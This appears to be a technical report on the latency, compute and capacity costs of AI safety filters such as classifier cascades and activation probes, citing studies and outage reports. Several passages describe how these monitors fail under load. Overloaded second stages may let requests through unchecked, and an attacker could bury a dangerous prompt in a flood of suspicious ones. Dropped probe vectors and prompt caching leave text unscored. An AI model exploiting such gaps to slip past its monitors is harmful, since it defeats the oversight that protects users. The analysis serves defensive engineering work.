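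In a test of the first tier for GPT-5, the classifier caught 96% of the biology conversations, and 74% of those it flagged were about biology. OpenAI prioritised catching dangerous conversations over avoiding false alarms. Even a topic filter that made no mistakes would send plenty of harmless text to the second tier, since most questions about biology are harmless. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of conversations that reaches the second tier, so outsiders can't work out the average delay it adds.

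The number of checks depends on what the model does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final output at each turn. If an agent calls ten tools before answering, there are 12 things to scan.

The second tier can also add more delay than its token cost suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These generated an average of 233 tokens to check a prompt and 250 to check an answer, while the other classifiers generated one. With output tokens priced at five times as much as input tokens, the reasoning raised the cost of classification by only about 12%, because most of the cost came from reading the long prompts. But at 20 milliseconds per token, generating 250 tokens would take 5 seconds. OpenAI's monitor may be faster or slower than that, but it also has to generate its reasoning one token at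 a time.

OpenAI may make previously flagged users of the GPT-5 programming interface wait those seconds by holding back the answer until the monitor has cleared it. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model generates, and interrupt if the monitor finds something dangerous. OpenAI reports "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers but doesn't explain what happens to an answer when a tier fails. Neither account of the two tiers includes a measurement of delay.

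### When suspicious traffic triples

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests per second and its first stage sends 5.5% of them, or 55 per second, to the second stage. If the second stage can handle 110 per second, it runs at half capacity and few requests wait long.

Then the share of requests sent to the second stage triples to 16.5%. Attackers could cause this, but so could a disease outbreak that leads thousands of people to ask about viruses, especially if the first stage sorts by topic. The second stage now receives 165 requests per second and can complete 110, so the backlog grows by 55 requests every second.

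After one minute, 3,300 requests are waiting, and a new request waits 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 33,000 are waiting, and the wait is five minutes. If the surge then ends, the second stage takes another ten minutes to clear the backlog, because it has 55 requests per second of spare capacity.

Nearly none of this shows up in the average. The other 83.5% of requests never reach the second stage, so the median user notices nothing. If the filter normally adds 1% to the service's total computation, it could add at most about 2% during the surge, since the second stage can't do more than twice its normal work.

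The operator has to decide what happens to the 55 requests per second that the second stage can't handle.

- Waiting keeps every check in place, but people with harmless questions wait for minutes, and many programs will give up and resend their requests, which adds to the load.
- Letting the excess through keeps the service fast, but a third of the suspicious requests then get no second check. An attacker who knew this could flood the first stage with suspicious-looking prompts and hide a dangerous one among them.
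- Refusing the excess keeps the service both fast and strict, but it turns away 5.5% of all requests. The normal refusal rate for Anthropic's production system is 0.05%, so refusals would rise more than a hundredfold.

During a surge, an operator can reduce the damage by raising the first stage's threshold. This lets through the least suspicious cases first, which is safer than choosing at random. Anthropic's system could also fall back on its probe alone, though its final verdict normally combines the probe, weighted at 0.55, with the classifier, weighted at 0.45. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone stopped attacks almost as well as the Haiku-based classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. During an outbreak, it could wrongly refuse researchers working on the disease.

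Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes what its system does when the second stage is full. They may have good reasons to keep this private, since an attacker could use the information.

### Rereading long conversations

So far c₂ has been constant, but a classifier that evaluates a whole conversation has more text to process at every turn. An agent that runs for an hour may add thousands of tokens at each step, in files, search results and error messages.

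Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. At the first turn the classifier reads 2,000 tokens, at the second 4,000, and at the fiftieth 100,000. In total it reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens,

although the conversation contains only 100,000. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total.

Prompt caching avoids most of this. The server keeps the KV cache from the previous check, so the classifier processes only the 2,000 new tokens at each turn. On Ramani and Tantawi's figures for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, processing 100,000 tokens takes about 2 seconds and processing 2,000 takes about 40 milliseconds. The 2-second figure is probably too low, because their formula omits the extra work of relating each token to all the text before it.

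Caching reduces processing even within a single answer if the classifier checks the answer in pieces. For the average Claude.ai exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample, checking the answer in pieces of 25 tokens would take 25 checks. The classifier would process about 490,000 tokens if it reread the whole exchange each time, compared with about 20,000 with a cache. Cunningham and colleagues write that prompt caching makes it feasible to check an answer continuously together with its prompt.

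Caching can also change a filter's cost relative to the model it protects. The 23.7% estimate assumes full price for every prompt token, for both the model and the classifier. Suppose the model has 90% of each prompt in its cache, at a tenth of the normal price. If the classifier benefits from caching in the same way, the overhead falls to about 17%. If the classifier has to reread everything, the overhead rises to about 79%, because the model costs less while the classifier costs the same.

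However, the cache takes up memory, about 13 GB for 100,000 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. If an agent spends ten minutes running a program between turns, the server has to either hold that memory the whole time or delete the cache and reprocess the conversation later. A busy server is more likely to delete it, so checks can become slower when the classifier has the least spare capacity.

The second stage of a cascade is at a disadvantage because it may not have processed any of the conversation before. If the first stage flags nothing until the fiftieth turn, the second has to process all 100,000 tokens before it can return a result. Long sessions also have more turns that the first stage could flag. If every turn had an independent 5.5% chance of being sent to the second stage, 94% of 50-turn sessions would reach it at least once. The real share is probably lower, because suspicious turns tend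 to cluster in the same conversations. Even so, a service that moves from short chats to long agent sessions can expect more of its conversations to reach the second stage, and each one to take longer there.

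## Probes that read the model's own activations

A probe doesn't have to reread a long conversation, because it uses activations that the protected model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues count two operations per parameter for each token, so the 27-billion-parameter model in their example needs about 54 billion operations per token. The probe adds 377,000 operations, or 0.0007%, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would add 15%.

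The probe's arithmetic adds too little work to cause a noticeable queue. On a simple server that is 99% busy, where waiting multiplies a percentage overhead by about 100, it would make the average request take 0.07% longer. But a running server also has to deliver the activations to the probe and may have to wait for the result. Either can take far longer than the arithmetic, so probes could still add queueing delay.

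### What developers count as the cost

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their preferred probe reads one layer in the middle of the model. A small neural network processes each token's activations, and the probe averages the results over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This needs more arithmetic than a weighted sum, but the probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model classifier with roughly similar accuracy. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute, though the difference in errors could be due to chance. These figures compare compute, not delay. The work informed the probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini.

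*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, compared several ways to reuse the protected model's computation when checking prompts. It assumed that a probe that keeps a running average of its scores adds 0.1% more computation. Two other methods need more than that.

- A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the last token. The protected model has to process the added text, at an assumed cost of 3%.
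- A retrained layer is a second copy of the model's final layer, trained to classify prompts. It takes its input from the layers below, and the assumed cost is 4.25%.

The retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that needed 25% extra computation. The running-average probe's performance fell between that of separate classifiers that needed 2% and 9%. The extra computation percentages for the running-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.

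The study also analyzes delay by working out which steps must wait for others. Among the single-stage methods for checking prompts, only the suffix probe and the retrained layer could delay the answer, since a small separate classifier can run in parallel. For checking answers, a probe can score each token as the model generates it, while a separate classifier is always at least one pass behind. The analysis leaves out how the extra work affects other users.

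### Getting the activations out of a running server

The probe in the 27-billion-parameter example reads about 188,000 activations per token across 46 layers, or 377 kilobytes in 16-bit form. For a decode step with 50 requests, it reads 19 megabytes. An H100 can read this much from its own memory in about 6 microseconds, so a probe that runs on the GPU spends almost no time waiting for data.

Many tools copy the activations to the CPU's memory and run the probe there. At 50 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for the link between GPU and CPU in current servers, the copy takes 0.4 milliseconds for the decode step and 15 milliseconds for a 2,000-token prompt. Reading a single layer would cut both times by a factor of 46. But in tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes reading fewer layers stopped fewer attacks.

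Even 0.4 milliseconds is small compared with a decode step of 10 milliseconds or more. The larger problem is how most tools access the activations.

A decode step consists of hundreds of small GPU operations. If the CPU issues them one at a time and the batch is small, the GPU finishes each operation before the next one arrives and spends much of its time idle. Serving programs avoid this by recording the sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single command. The standard way to read activations is a hook, a piece of Python code that the CPU runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. Replaying a graph doesn't run Python code, so the hook would never run. Tools that rely on hooks therefore turn CUDA graphs off for the whole server, which also slows requests that nobody is probing.

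*ProbeX*, an individual's open-source project, found that turning off CUDA graphs raised the time per output token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang when handling one request at a time. The project then replaced the hook with a GPU operation that becomes part of the recorded graph and copies one layer's activations to a fixed place in GPU memory at every step. This added about 0% to the time per token, and the activations matched those from an ordinary offline run almost exactly. Both setups used the same probe, so nearly all the overhead came from how the activations were extracted.

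The percentage slowdown should fall as the server gets busier, because a larger batch gives the GPU more to do in each step and the CPU more time to issue operations. Ramani and Tantawi's figures give a 6.8-millisecond step for one request with 1,000 cached tokens. Suppose turning off CUDA graphs raises this to 20 milliseconds because the CPU needs that long to issue the operations, regardless of batch size. With 50 such requests, a step would take 20 milliseconds instead of 10.4. With about 177, the GPU's own work would take 20 milliseconds and the slowdown would disappear.

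A test of *vLLM-Lens*, the hook-based tool that ProbeX used for comparison, fits this pattern. In a batch job with many requests in progress at once, the tool ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM when generating 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model and reading one layer. The smaller percentage can still do more harm, because a nearly full server has little idle time to absorb it. If every job takes 20% longer, a server that was more than 83% busy can no longer keep up.

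### Extraction under rising load

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on extracting activations under load, in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. In 30-second runs, they sent requests to an H100 at random intervals, at average rates from 1 to 256 per second, while copying every layer's activations to CPU memory.

Extracting activations with a hook-based plugin for vLLM raised the median time to first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds at only one request per second. The plugin makes the GPU wait for every copy and prevents the use of CUDA graphs. The team's own software, DMI-Lib, copies activations to a reserved area of GPU memory and moves them to the CPU while the GPU continues with the next operations. At up to 16 requests per second, it added less than 10% to the time per output token. For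 Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Yu and colleagues also tested a debugging feature of TensorRT-LLM that copies activations after every step while the GPU waits. At low request rates, the time per output token was about twice that of plain vLLM. The time to first token began to climb steeply at a much lower request rate than with plain vLLM. They attribute this to lower throughput, as expected from the queueing argument. But they compare two different serving programs and don't report results for TensorRT-LLM with the debugging feature off, so some of the gap may not come from extraction.

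DMI-Lib's approach works as long as the link to the CPU can keep up. In a prefill-only test, where activations appear fastest, extracting from a small set of points added 13% to 32% to the running time. Extracting from 325 points, including the large tables that show how strongly each token attends to each other token, added 575% to 726%. A larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. Letting the software skip some requests cut the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%, but a safety filter that did this would leave the skipped requests unchecked.

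Reserving 2 gigabytes of memory also reduced the largest batch that fitted on the GPU with a 14-billion-parameter model, from 124 requests to 116 in one set-up and from 183 to 180 in another.

A simple probe needs far less data than Yu and colleagues extracted, so their figures probably overstate its overhead. vLLM recently added built-in activation extraction, but according to the DMI-Lib team's *Beyond Hidden States* (ProjectDMX), it saves the activations to files for training and offline analysis.

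### Waiting for the probe's result

If a probe has to stop a harmful answer before the model generates the next token, generation must wait for the probe's result. A probe that only observes just needs to receive the activations.

Undercurrent, the library that Khatri describes, offers both kinds. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can end the request. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue while generation continues. For inline probes, the added time per step is approximately

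the sum over all inline probes of m × (t_c + t_p),

where m is the number of activation vectors the probe reads in that step, t_c is the time to copy one vector to the CPU, and t_p is the time the probe spends on it. One token at one layer gives one vector.

Khatri measured t_p with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a laptop CPU processing one sequence at a time. A very simple probe took about 24 microseconds per vector, and a small neural network took about 160. Eight of the neural networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. Total speed with probes was within 7% of the speed without them, and some runs with probes were faster. The speed without probes varied by about 5%, so the size of the overhead can't be determined from these totals. Khatri makes no claim about GPUs, where steps are much shorter. On a 6.8-millisecond step, the same 1.28 milliseconds would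 be 19%.

The formula also implies that the delay grows with the number of probed requests in a batch, which a test with one sequence can't show. On vLLM, m includes the vectors from all of those requests, so a step with 50 requests and eight probed layers has 400 vectors. The simple probe would take 9.6 milliseconds at 24 microseconds per vector, and the neural network would take 64 milliseconds at 160 microseconds per vector. A normal step with 50 requests takes 10.4 milliseconds, so even the simple probe would nearly double the step time for every request in the batch. These figures are projected from laptop measurements and leave out copying time. A probe that scored all 50 requests in one GPU operation would avoid most of the delay, and Khatri lists probes that run on the GPU as future work.

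Undercurrent lets the operator limit how long generation waits for a probe. If the time runs out, the request either continues unchecked or ends. Khatri's example sets the limit at 250 milliseconds. On vLLM, waiting for a probe stalls the whole batch, so one slow check could delay 50 users by the time 24 normal steps take. The library includes a warning about this, and its documentation recommends a different mode for many simultaneous requests.

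A safeguard against repeated timeouts may make the delay worse. After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent switches the probe back to the default mode, in which generation waits as long as the probe takes. If the probe is slow on every token, each wait would then exceed the operator's time limit.

The vLLM version also requires CUDA graphs to be off, so it incurs the performance penalty that ProbeX measured. When a probe triggers a stop, vLLM has usually scheduled the next step already, so the model generates at least one more token.

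### When an asynchronous probe falls behind

An asynchronous probe can delay generation only when its queue is full. Operators can set Undercurrent to discard the oldest vector in a full queue, discard the new one, or hold generation until there is room.

Khatri tested all three on the laptop with an artificially slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per vector. GPT-2 produced a token about every 47 milliseconds, and the queue had room for four vectors.

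| When the queue is full | Median time to last token | Vectors checked | Vectors lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 2.96 s | – | – |
| Discard the oldest | 2.67 s | 479 | 529 |
| Discard the newest | 2.69 s | 503 | 505 |
| Hold generation | 5.96 s | 1,008 | 0 |

Queueing theory predicts these results closely. A probe that takes 100 milliseconds to check a vector can check 47% of them if one arrives every 47 milliseconds. Under the two policies that discard vectors, the probe checked 48% and 50%. A longer queue would have delayed the losses, but the probe would have checked the same share of the vectors in a long enough answer. Making generation wait for the probe kept every vector but slowed the model to the probe's speed, about ten tokens per second.

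When a safety filter loses vectors, half the answer goes unchecked, and the gaps appear when the probe is most overloaded. The same loss may be acceptable for a monitor that gathers statistics.

### A monitor that checks every token

*ADTGuard* describes a monitor that falls between a simple probe and a separate classifier. For each token, the monitor chooses four layers and reads their activations, and it keeps a running estimate of the answer's risk. The service withholds each token until the monitor has checked it.

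The monitor has 15.6 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it protects. It should add about 0.2% to the computation, by the rule of two operations per parameter. In a test on one A800 GPU, a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds with the monitor and 19.3 without it, an increase of 12.36%. The first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104. Arithmetic therefore can't account for most of the added time, which probably comes from issuing many small operations and from waiting, at every token, for the result to reach the CPU.

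A production version could be faster, because the test didn't use CUDA graphs or overlap the monitor's work with the model's. But the unmonitored model was also slow, at 18.8 milliseconds per token. If a better serving program halved that time and the monitor still took 2.3 milliseconds, the monitor would add about 25% to the time per token.

The test ran one request at a time. A step with 50 requests might take only about 2.3 milliseconds longer if the monitor checks the whole batch at once, but it would take 117 milliseconds longer if the monitor checks requests one after another.

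### What prompt caching hides from a probe

A probe can read only activations that the model computes, and prompt caching lets the server skip many of them. *PrefixChain* (2026) explains that SGLang searches a tree of stored prompts to find the beginning that a new prompt shares with an earlier one. According to Shewale and colleagues, vLLM finds it by comparing prompts in blocks that are normally 16 tokens long.

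The cache stores only each token's keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens, and not the activations that a probe reads. If the whole prompt is cached, the server computes only the last token, so the probe has no activations to read for the earlier ones.

A probe that reads only the last prompt token still works with caching, because the model computes that token's activations from the stored keys and values of all the earlier tokens. *ProbeX* found these activations practically identical with and without caching. But a probe that looks for a harmful passage anywhere in the prompt has to score every token, and such a probe missed 94.4% of them on a workload where many prompts began with the same text.

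That share is realistic for AI agents. *TraceLab* (2026) found that two coding agents, Claude and Codex, took about 96% of their prompt tokens from the cache. The share was highest, at 97.5%, when an agent continued right after using a tool. It fell to 84.4% when a person sent the next message, since the server may delete the cached results while the person is thinking.

The general remedy in ProbeX is to ignore the cache and recompute the prompt, which reduced throughput by a factor of about 2.2, even though the probe itself needs almost no arithmetic. A server that could complete 100 requests per second would then complete about 45, so the queue would keep growing on any server that had been running above about 45% of capacity.

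Recomputing may be unnecessary if the probe processed the text the first time. The server could store the probe's running score with each cache block and resume from there. Cunningham and colleagues note that a probe using a running average needs to store only one number between tokens. Even a 4-byte score for every token would be tiny compared with the 128 KiB per token that Llama-3.1-8B needs for its keys and values.

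This works only if the same probe was running when the text entered the cache. An operator who replaces the probe, or who checks only some customers' traffic, would have to clear the old entries or recompute them. The server would be temporarily slower afterward, so the best time to make such a change would be when traffic is low.

### How much of the cost reaches other users

The table shows the results of applying the formula for a simple server to the overheads in this section, assuming that all the extra time uses capacity that users need.

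| Source of the extra work | Extra work | Server 50% busy before | 80% busy | 90% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of a linear probe on all layers | 0.0007% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Running-average probe, Anthropic's 2025 assumption | 0.1% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1% |
| One retrained layer, Anthropic's 2025 assumption | 4.25% | +9% | +26% | +69% |
| ADTGuard's monitor, as tested | 12.4% | +28% | 2.2 times as long | over capacity |
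| Recomputing cached prompts | 120% | over capacity | over capacity | over capacity |

A large pool of servers would have smaller increases below full capacity, but "over capacity" would stay the same.

A probe's arithmetic takes so little capacity that it wouldn't add a noticeable queueing delay even on a nearly full server. Its integration can still add one unless the probe runs on the GPU as part of the recorded graph, scores the whole batch together and doesn't make generation wait for the CPU. ProbeX shows that reading activations this way can add about 0% overhead, but its headline figure is for one request at a time. Yu and colleagues tested at higher loads and measured a small overhead while extracting far more data than most probes need. A well-built probe therefore probably delays other users' requests very little, though neither project tested a complete safety filter that blocks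 answers on a busy server.

Anthropic and Google can build probes directly into their serving systems, so the performance penalties for hooks in open-source software may not apply to them.

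## Spare capacity, added hardware and blocked requests

The "over capacity" entries in the tables so far are for an operator that switches on a filter without adding machines. If a filter adds 1% to the work, an AI company that rents its hardware can keep the queue as short as before by renting about 1% more servers and paying about 1% more.

### How many servers restore the old wait

Planners of call centres have long used a rule for this, called square-root staffing. Suppose requests keep R servers busy on average. Because requests arrive at random, the number of servers they need at any moment varies around R. With plenty of servers, that number follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √R. The operator therefore needs R servers for the average load and a reserve proportional to √R:

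servers = R + β√R.

With a larger β, the reserve is larger and fewer requests wait. If β stays constant as the service grows, the share of requests that wait stays roughly constant.

With R = 100 and β = 1, the staffing rule R + β√R gives 110 servers. A filter that adds 1% to the processing time of every request raises R to 101, and the rule then gives 101 + √101 ≈ 111 servers. The Erlang C formula gives the waiting times.

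| | Servers busy on average | Servers | Requests that wait | Average wait, in service times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 110 | 24% | 0.024 |
| 1% filter, no added server | 101 | 110 | 28% | 0.032 |
| 1% filter, one added server | 101 | 111 | 24% | 0.024 |

One more server, or 0.9% more hardware, brings the wait back to where it was. Hardware costs rise by a slightly smaller percentage than the work does because the reserve grows only half as fast as the load. A filter that adds 23.7% to the work would need about 135 servers, or 23% more. The extra servers remove only the added queueing delay. If the filter is on the critical path, it still adds its own running time to each request.

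Real traffic comes in heavier bursts than the rule assumes. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day record of Azure's OpenAI services in which burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. If bursts doubled the standard deviation, the operator would need 120 servers instead of 110. A 1% filter would still require only about one more server.

Small operators can only add capacity in whole GPUs. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning tool based on Erlang C, calculates that 7 H100s can serve 100 requests per second within a latency target of 500 milliseconds, and that they reach their limit at 130. A filter that adds 1% to the computing load would need no new hardware at 100 requests per second, but at 129 it would need at least one more GPU, a 14% increase in the fleet.

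### When machines arrive too late

Suppose demand on the 110 servers jumps from 100 to 115 servers' worth of work and stays there for five minutes. Without a filter, the backlog grows by 5 server-seconds every second. After five minutes it reaches 1,500 server-seconds, so a new request waits about 14 seconds. A filter that adds 1% to the work raises the load to 116.15 servers' worth and the wait to about 17 seconds.

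The extra wait is roughly 1% of the time the overload has lasted, so after an hour it would be about 38 seconds. If the operator had added the one server before switching on the filter, the wait after five minutes would be 13.9 seconds, compared with 13.6 without a filter. The objection therefore holds during a surge if the operator planned for the filter, but not if nobody added the server or if the filter's own work grows during the surge, as a cascade's can.

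Failures elsewhere can also cause surges. Google Cloud reported that after a power failure in its London region in October 2026, database and computing work moved to neighbouring data centres, filled them, and began to queue for admission.

A new server can't process requests until it has loaded the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Loading it at 5 gigabytes per second takes more than three minutes, on top of the time the operator needs to notice the surge and obtain the machine.

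Ramani and Tantawi tested how well software can keep up with changing traffic. They built an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies of a model, around their formula for step time. About every 42 seconds, the program measures traffic and latency, re-estimates the formula's three constants, predicts the latency for different numbers of copies, and chooses the cheapest number that meets the targets. They compared it with an existing autoscaler's rule, which is based on tokens per second and has no latency target.

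Both ran Llama-3.1-8B on H100s under the same 44-minute load, which rose fourfold in two three-minute ramps and then fell. In one test, prompts had 1,024 tokens and the target for the average time to first token was 50 milliseconds.

| | Queueing model | Throughput rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles that missed the target | 7 of 64 | 22 of 64 |
| Average number of copies | 1.88 | 1.81 |
| Largest number of copies | 3 | 5 |
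| Longest queue | 0 | 194 requests |
| Average time to first token in the worst cycle | 73 ms | 7.8 s |

The throughput rule used 4% fewer copies on average than the queueing model, but it let a queue build up and later ran five copies, probably to clear it. In the other test, with short prompts and long answers, neither program had a queue. The throughput rule used 28% fewer copies but missed the target for time per token in 5 of 64 cycles, while the queueing model met it in all 63. Across both tests, the queueing model missed a target in 7 of 127 cycles and the throughput rule in 27 of 128.

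An autoscaler of this kind should adjust to a filter on the same GPU without special instructions, because the extra work would slow the steps and change the estimated constants. There is limited evidence that it would adjust in time. Ramani and Tantawi ran each set-up once, judged each cycle by its average latency rather than its slowest requests, and raised the load over minutes, not seconds. Their program also reacts only to traffic that has already arrived. They suggest forecasting demand far enough ahead to load the model before a surge.

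### When there are no machines to add

For months in 2026, demand for Anthropic's services exceeded what its hardware could handle. From 26 March, people on its free, Pro and Max plans used up their five-hour allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) attributes the company's "aggressive rate caps" to its struggle to meet developers' needs.

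The peak-hour reduction for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lasted almost six weeks. Anthropic removed it for Pro and Max accounts on 6 May, when it announced a deal for more than 220,000 GPUs that would become available within the month. Nearly a gigawatt of capacity from Amazon was due by the end of 2026, and supply from Google and Broadcom was due to start in 2027. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that, even after the May deal, Anthropic warned in August that capacity might be tight over the coming weeks.

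An operator's capacity can be fixed for weeks but grow a great deal within a year. While it is fixed, a filter that adds 1% to the work of each request reduces the number of requests the operator can handle by about 1%. If the operator controls demand with usage limits, users get slightly smaller allowances instead of longer waits.

A filter that adds 1% to the computing load also adds little compared with the growth that causes such shortages. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early May, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. That is growth of about 1% a day. If demand for computing grew at the same rate, the filter would bring on a shortage one day sooner, and one that adds 23.7% would bring it on about three weeks sooner.

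Customers can face a fixed limit even when the cloud company has spare machines. According to *Performance and latency*, part of Microsoft's Azure documentation, a provisioned deployment gives the customer a set amount of processing capacity, while a standard deployment has a quota in tokens per minute. The quota determines how many calls Azure admits but doesn't guarantee that they will run at that rate. If answers slow down without getting longer, the guide advises customers to check how much of their capacity is in use. It doesn't explain whether Azure's content filter uses any of the capacity that a provisioned customer has paid for.

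A customer who builds a filter can reach a token quota sooner than one who doesn't. Suppose the quota is 100,000 tokens per minute, and each request has a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. The customer can send 76 requests per minute. If the customer first asks the same deployment to classify each prompt with a one-word verdict, the prompt counts twice and the limit falls to 43. The classification adds little computation time because the model generates only one token, but it uses about 1,000 tokens of the quota.

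An organisation that runs a model on two GPUs it owns has a similar problem. It can't add 1% to its hardware, and a third GPU may take months to arrive. The figures for a single simple server are a better guide for this organisation than those for a pool of a hundred.

### How full real services run

In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran its service on an average of 226.75 machines with eight GPUs each, according to an account reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. That was 82% of the peak of 278 machines. DeepSeek ran the service on all its machines during the busiest daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night.

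These figures count the machines assigned to the service and don't measure how busy each one was. DeepSeek reduced the number of machines when demand fell, so those still in service at night could have been as busy as at midday. The account suggests that a filter needing 1% more machines at night would have left two or three fewer for research. At midday there were no more machines to move to the service, so a filter would have had to use whatever spare capacity the machines still had.

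A user of vLLM's forum calculated a much larger gap between peak and average from a record of 3.54 billion requests at Alibaba. In *Structural GPU waste in DeepSeek-R1 inference anyone else measuring this*, the user estimates that at least 44% of GPU capacity goes unused, with the formula

unused share = 1 − average demand / peak demand.

That implies a peak about 1.8 times the average. The same formula gives 18% for DeepSeek's machine counts. The formula assumes that an operator keeps enough GPUs for the peak running all day, which DeepSeek avoided. A forum post is also weak evidence for the exact figure. Whatever the figure, GPUs that are idle at night don't shorten queues during the day.

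Anthropic's limits also suggest a strong daily cycle. *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) explains that Anthropic doubled usage allowances outside the weekday peak for two weeks that month. A company short of GPUs around the clock would have had little reason to do this. But we can't tell from the limits how full the servers were at the peak. MarketWatch, in the article on Morningstar's site, describes the caps as a way to avoid overwhelming the servers, and a cap that works keeps utilisation below the level at which long queues form.

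Shortages at other companies are harder to interpret. Vapi, which builds voice agents, reported rate limits on Google's Gemini models for eight days from 27 January 2026 while Google resolved capacity problems, according to IsDown's *Google Gemini Rate Limiting* (2026). This is a customer's account of the cause and includes no utilisation figure.

Outages are even weaker evidence, because a software fault can stop a service with spare capacity. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models failed for more than half an hour, and one model had the same error rate for another 80 minutes. On 23 November, problems across all current Claude models lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic's public updates don't give the cause of either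 incident.

None of these companies has published the share of its serving capacity in use at the busiest times, which is required for the queueing formulas. The evidence makes it likely that large services come close to their limits for some hours of the day, but it doesn't show whether a service peaks at 80% or 97% of capacity, and a filter's effect on waiting differs greatly between the two.

### Requests that the filter stops

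A filter can also reduce the load, because a prompt that it blocks before generation needs no answer. Let the average answer take 1 unit of work. Suppose the filter takes ε units per request, and the requests it blocks would have accounted for a share b of all generation. The average work per request is then

ε + 1 − b,

which is less than 1 only if b is greater than ε. A filter that costs 1% of generation pays for itself if it blocks more than 1% of the work.

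The filter adds 1% to the service's work. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, blocking requests saves about 0.05%, so the net increase is about 0.95%. To break even, the blocked requests would have to take 20 times as much work as the average request.

Blocking a request often saves less than the work of a whole answer. If the filter runs in parallel with the model, the model may have processed the prompt before the filter finishes. If the filter also checks the answer, it may stop a request only after hundreds of tokens. Even without the filter, the model would have given many harmful prompts only a short refusal. If blocking saves a fraction s of the work, the filter breaks even when b × s = ε. With s at one half, a filter that adds 1% to the work has to block requests that account for 2% of it.

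During a flood of abusive traffic, a filter can reduce queueing delay. If ordinary requests keep 100 of the same 110 servers busy and attackers send prompts that would occupy another 20, the load without a filter is 120 servers, and the queue grows until the attack ends. Suppose a filter uses 1% of that load to check every request and stops 90% of the attackers' prompts before generation. Checking then takes 1.2 servers, ordinary requests take just under 100, and the attackers' remaining prompts take 2. The total is about 103 servers, so the service keeps up.

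A cascade would save less work, because it would send most of the flood to its more compute-intensive second stage. If that check takes a fifth as much computation as an answer, the flood adds roughly 4 more servers' worth of work and the total stays below 110. If it takes half as much, the total is about 113 and the queue grows again, unless the second stage has its own hardware.

The filter protects the service only from floods of text that it recognises as harmful. Attackers who want to slow the service down can ask for long, harmless essays, and the filter adds 1% to the work of answering each request. A cap on requests per account works against both kinds of flood and needs almost no computation.

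### Filters that slowed or stopped a service

No AI company appears to have published a case in which a filter that was working normally made users' requests queue for longer. Most documented incidents are failures, partly because companies wouldn't write an incident report about a very small delay. In the example with 110 servers, a filter without added hardware raises the average wait by less than a hundredth of a service time.

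The best-documented failure happened at Google on 27 February 2026. Google's incident report, copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), traces it to a configuration change in a safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models. Certain requests then caused the filtering service to lose capacity, and customers received errors that usually mean a system is overloaded. Automatic monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They reversed the change and added capacity to the filter, and the service recovered 1 hour and 58 minutes after the trouble began. An early notice on Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) page mentioned only a configuration change, so customers couldn't tell at first that a filter was involved.

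The incident shows that a filter can be a shared station that every model depends on. Customers who had paid for reserved model capacity also got errors, so the reservation didn't protect them from a shortage in the filter. The incident also suggests that Google's system returns errors rather than unfiltered answers when its filter can't keep up. But a fault caused the incident, and the report describes failed requests and doesn't measure delay.

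OpenAI's Moderation API comes closer to a case of queueing. It is a stand-alone filter that developers can call from their own products, so a product that waits for its result slows down when the filter does. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI reported higher error rates and latency, and the service improved after the company added capacity. The notices ran from 16:44 to 17:57 UTC, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). The improvement after adding capacity suggests that the filter had too little, although OpenAI doesn't state the cause or the size of the delay. The incident also indicates how quickly a large company can add hardware to a small service, in this case in about an hour.

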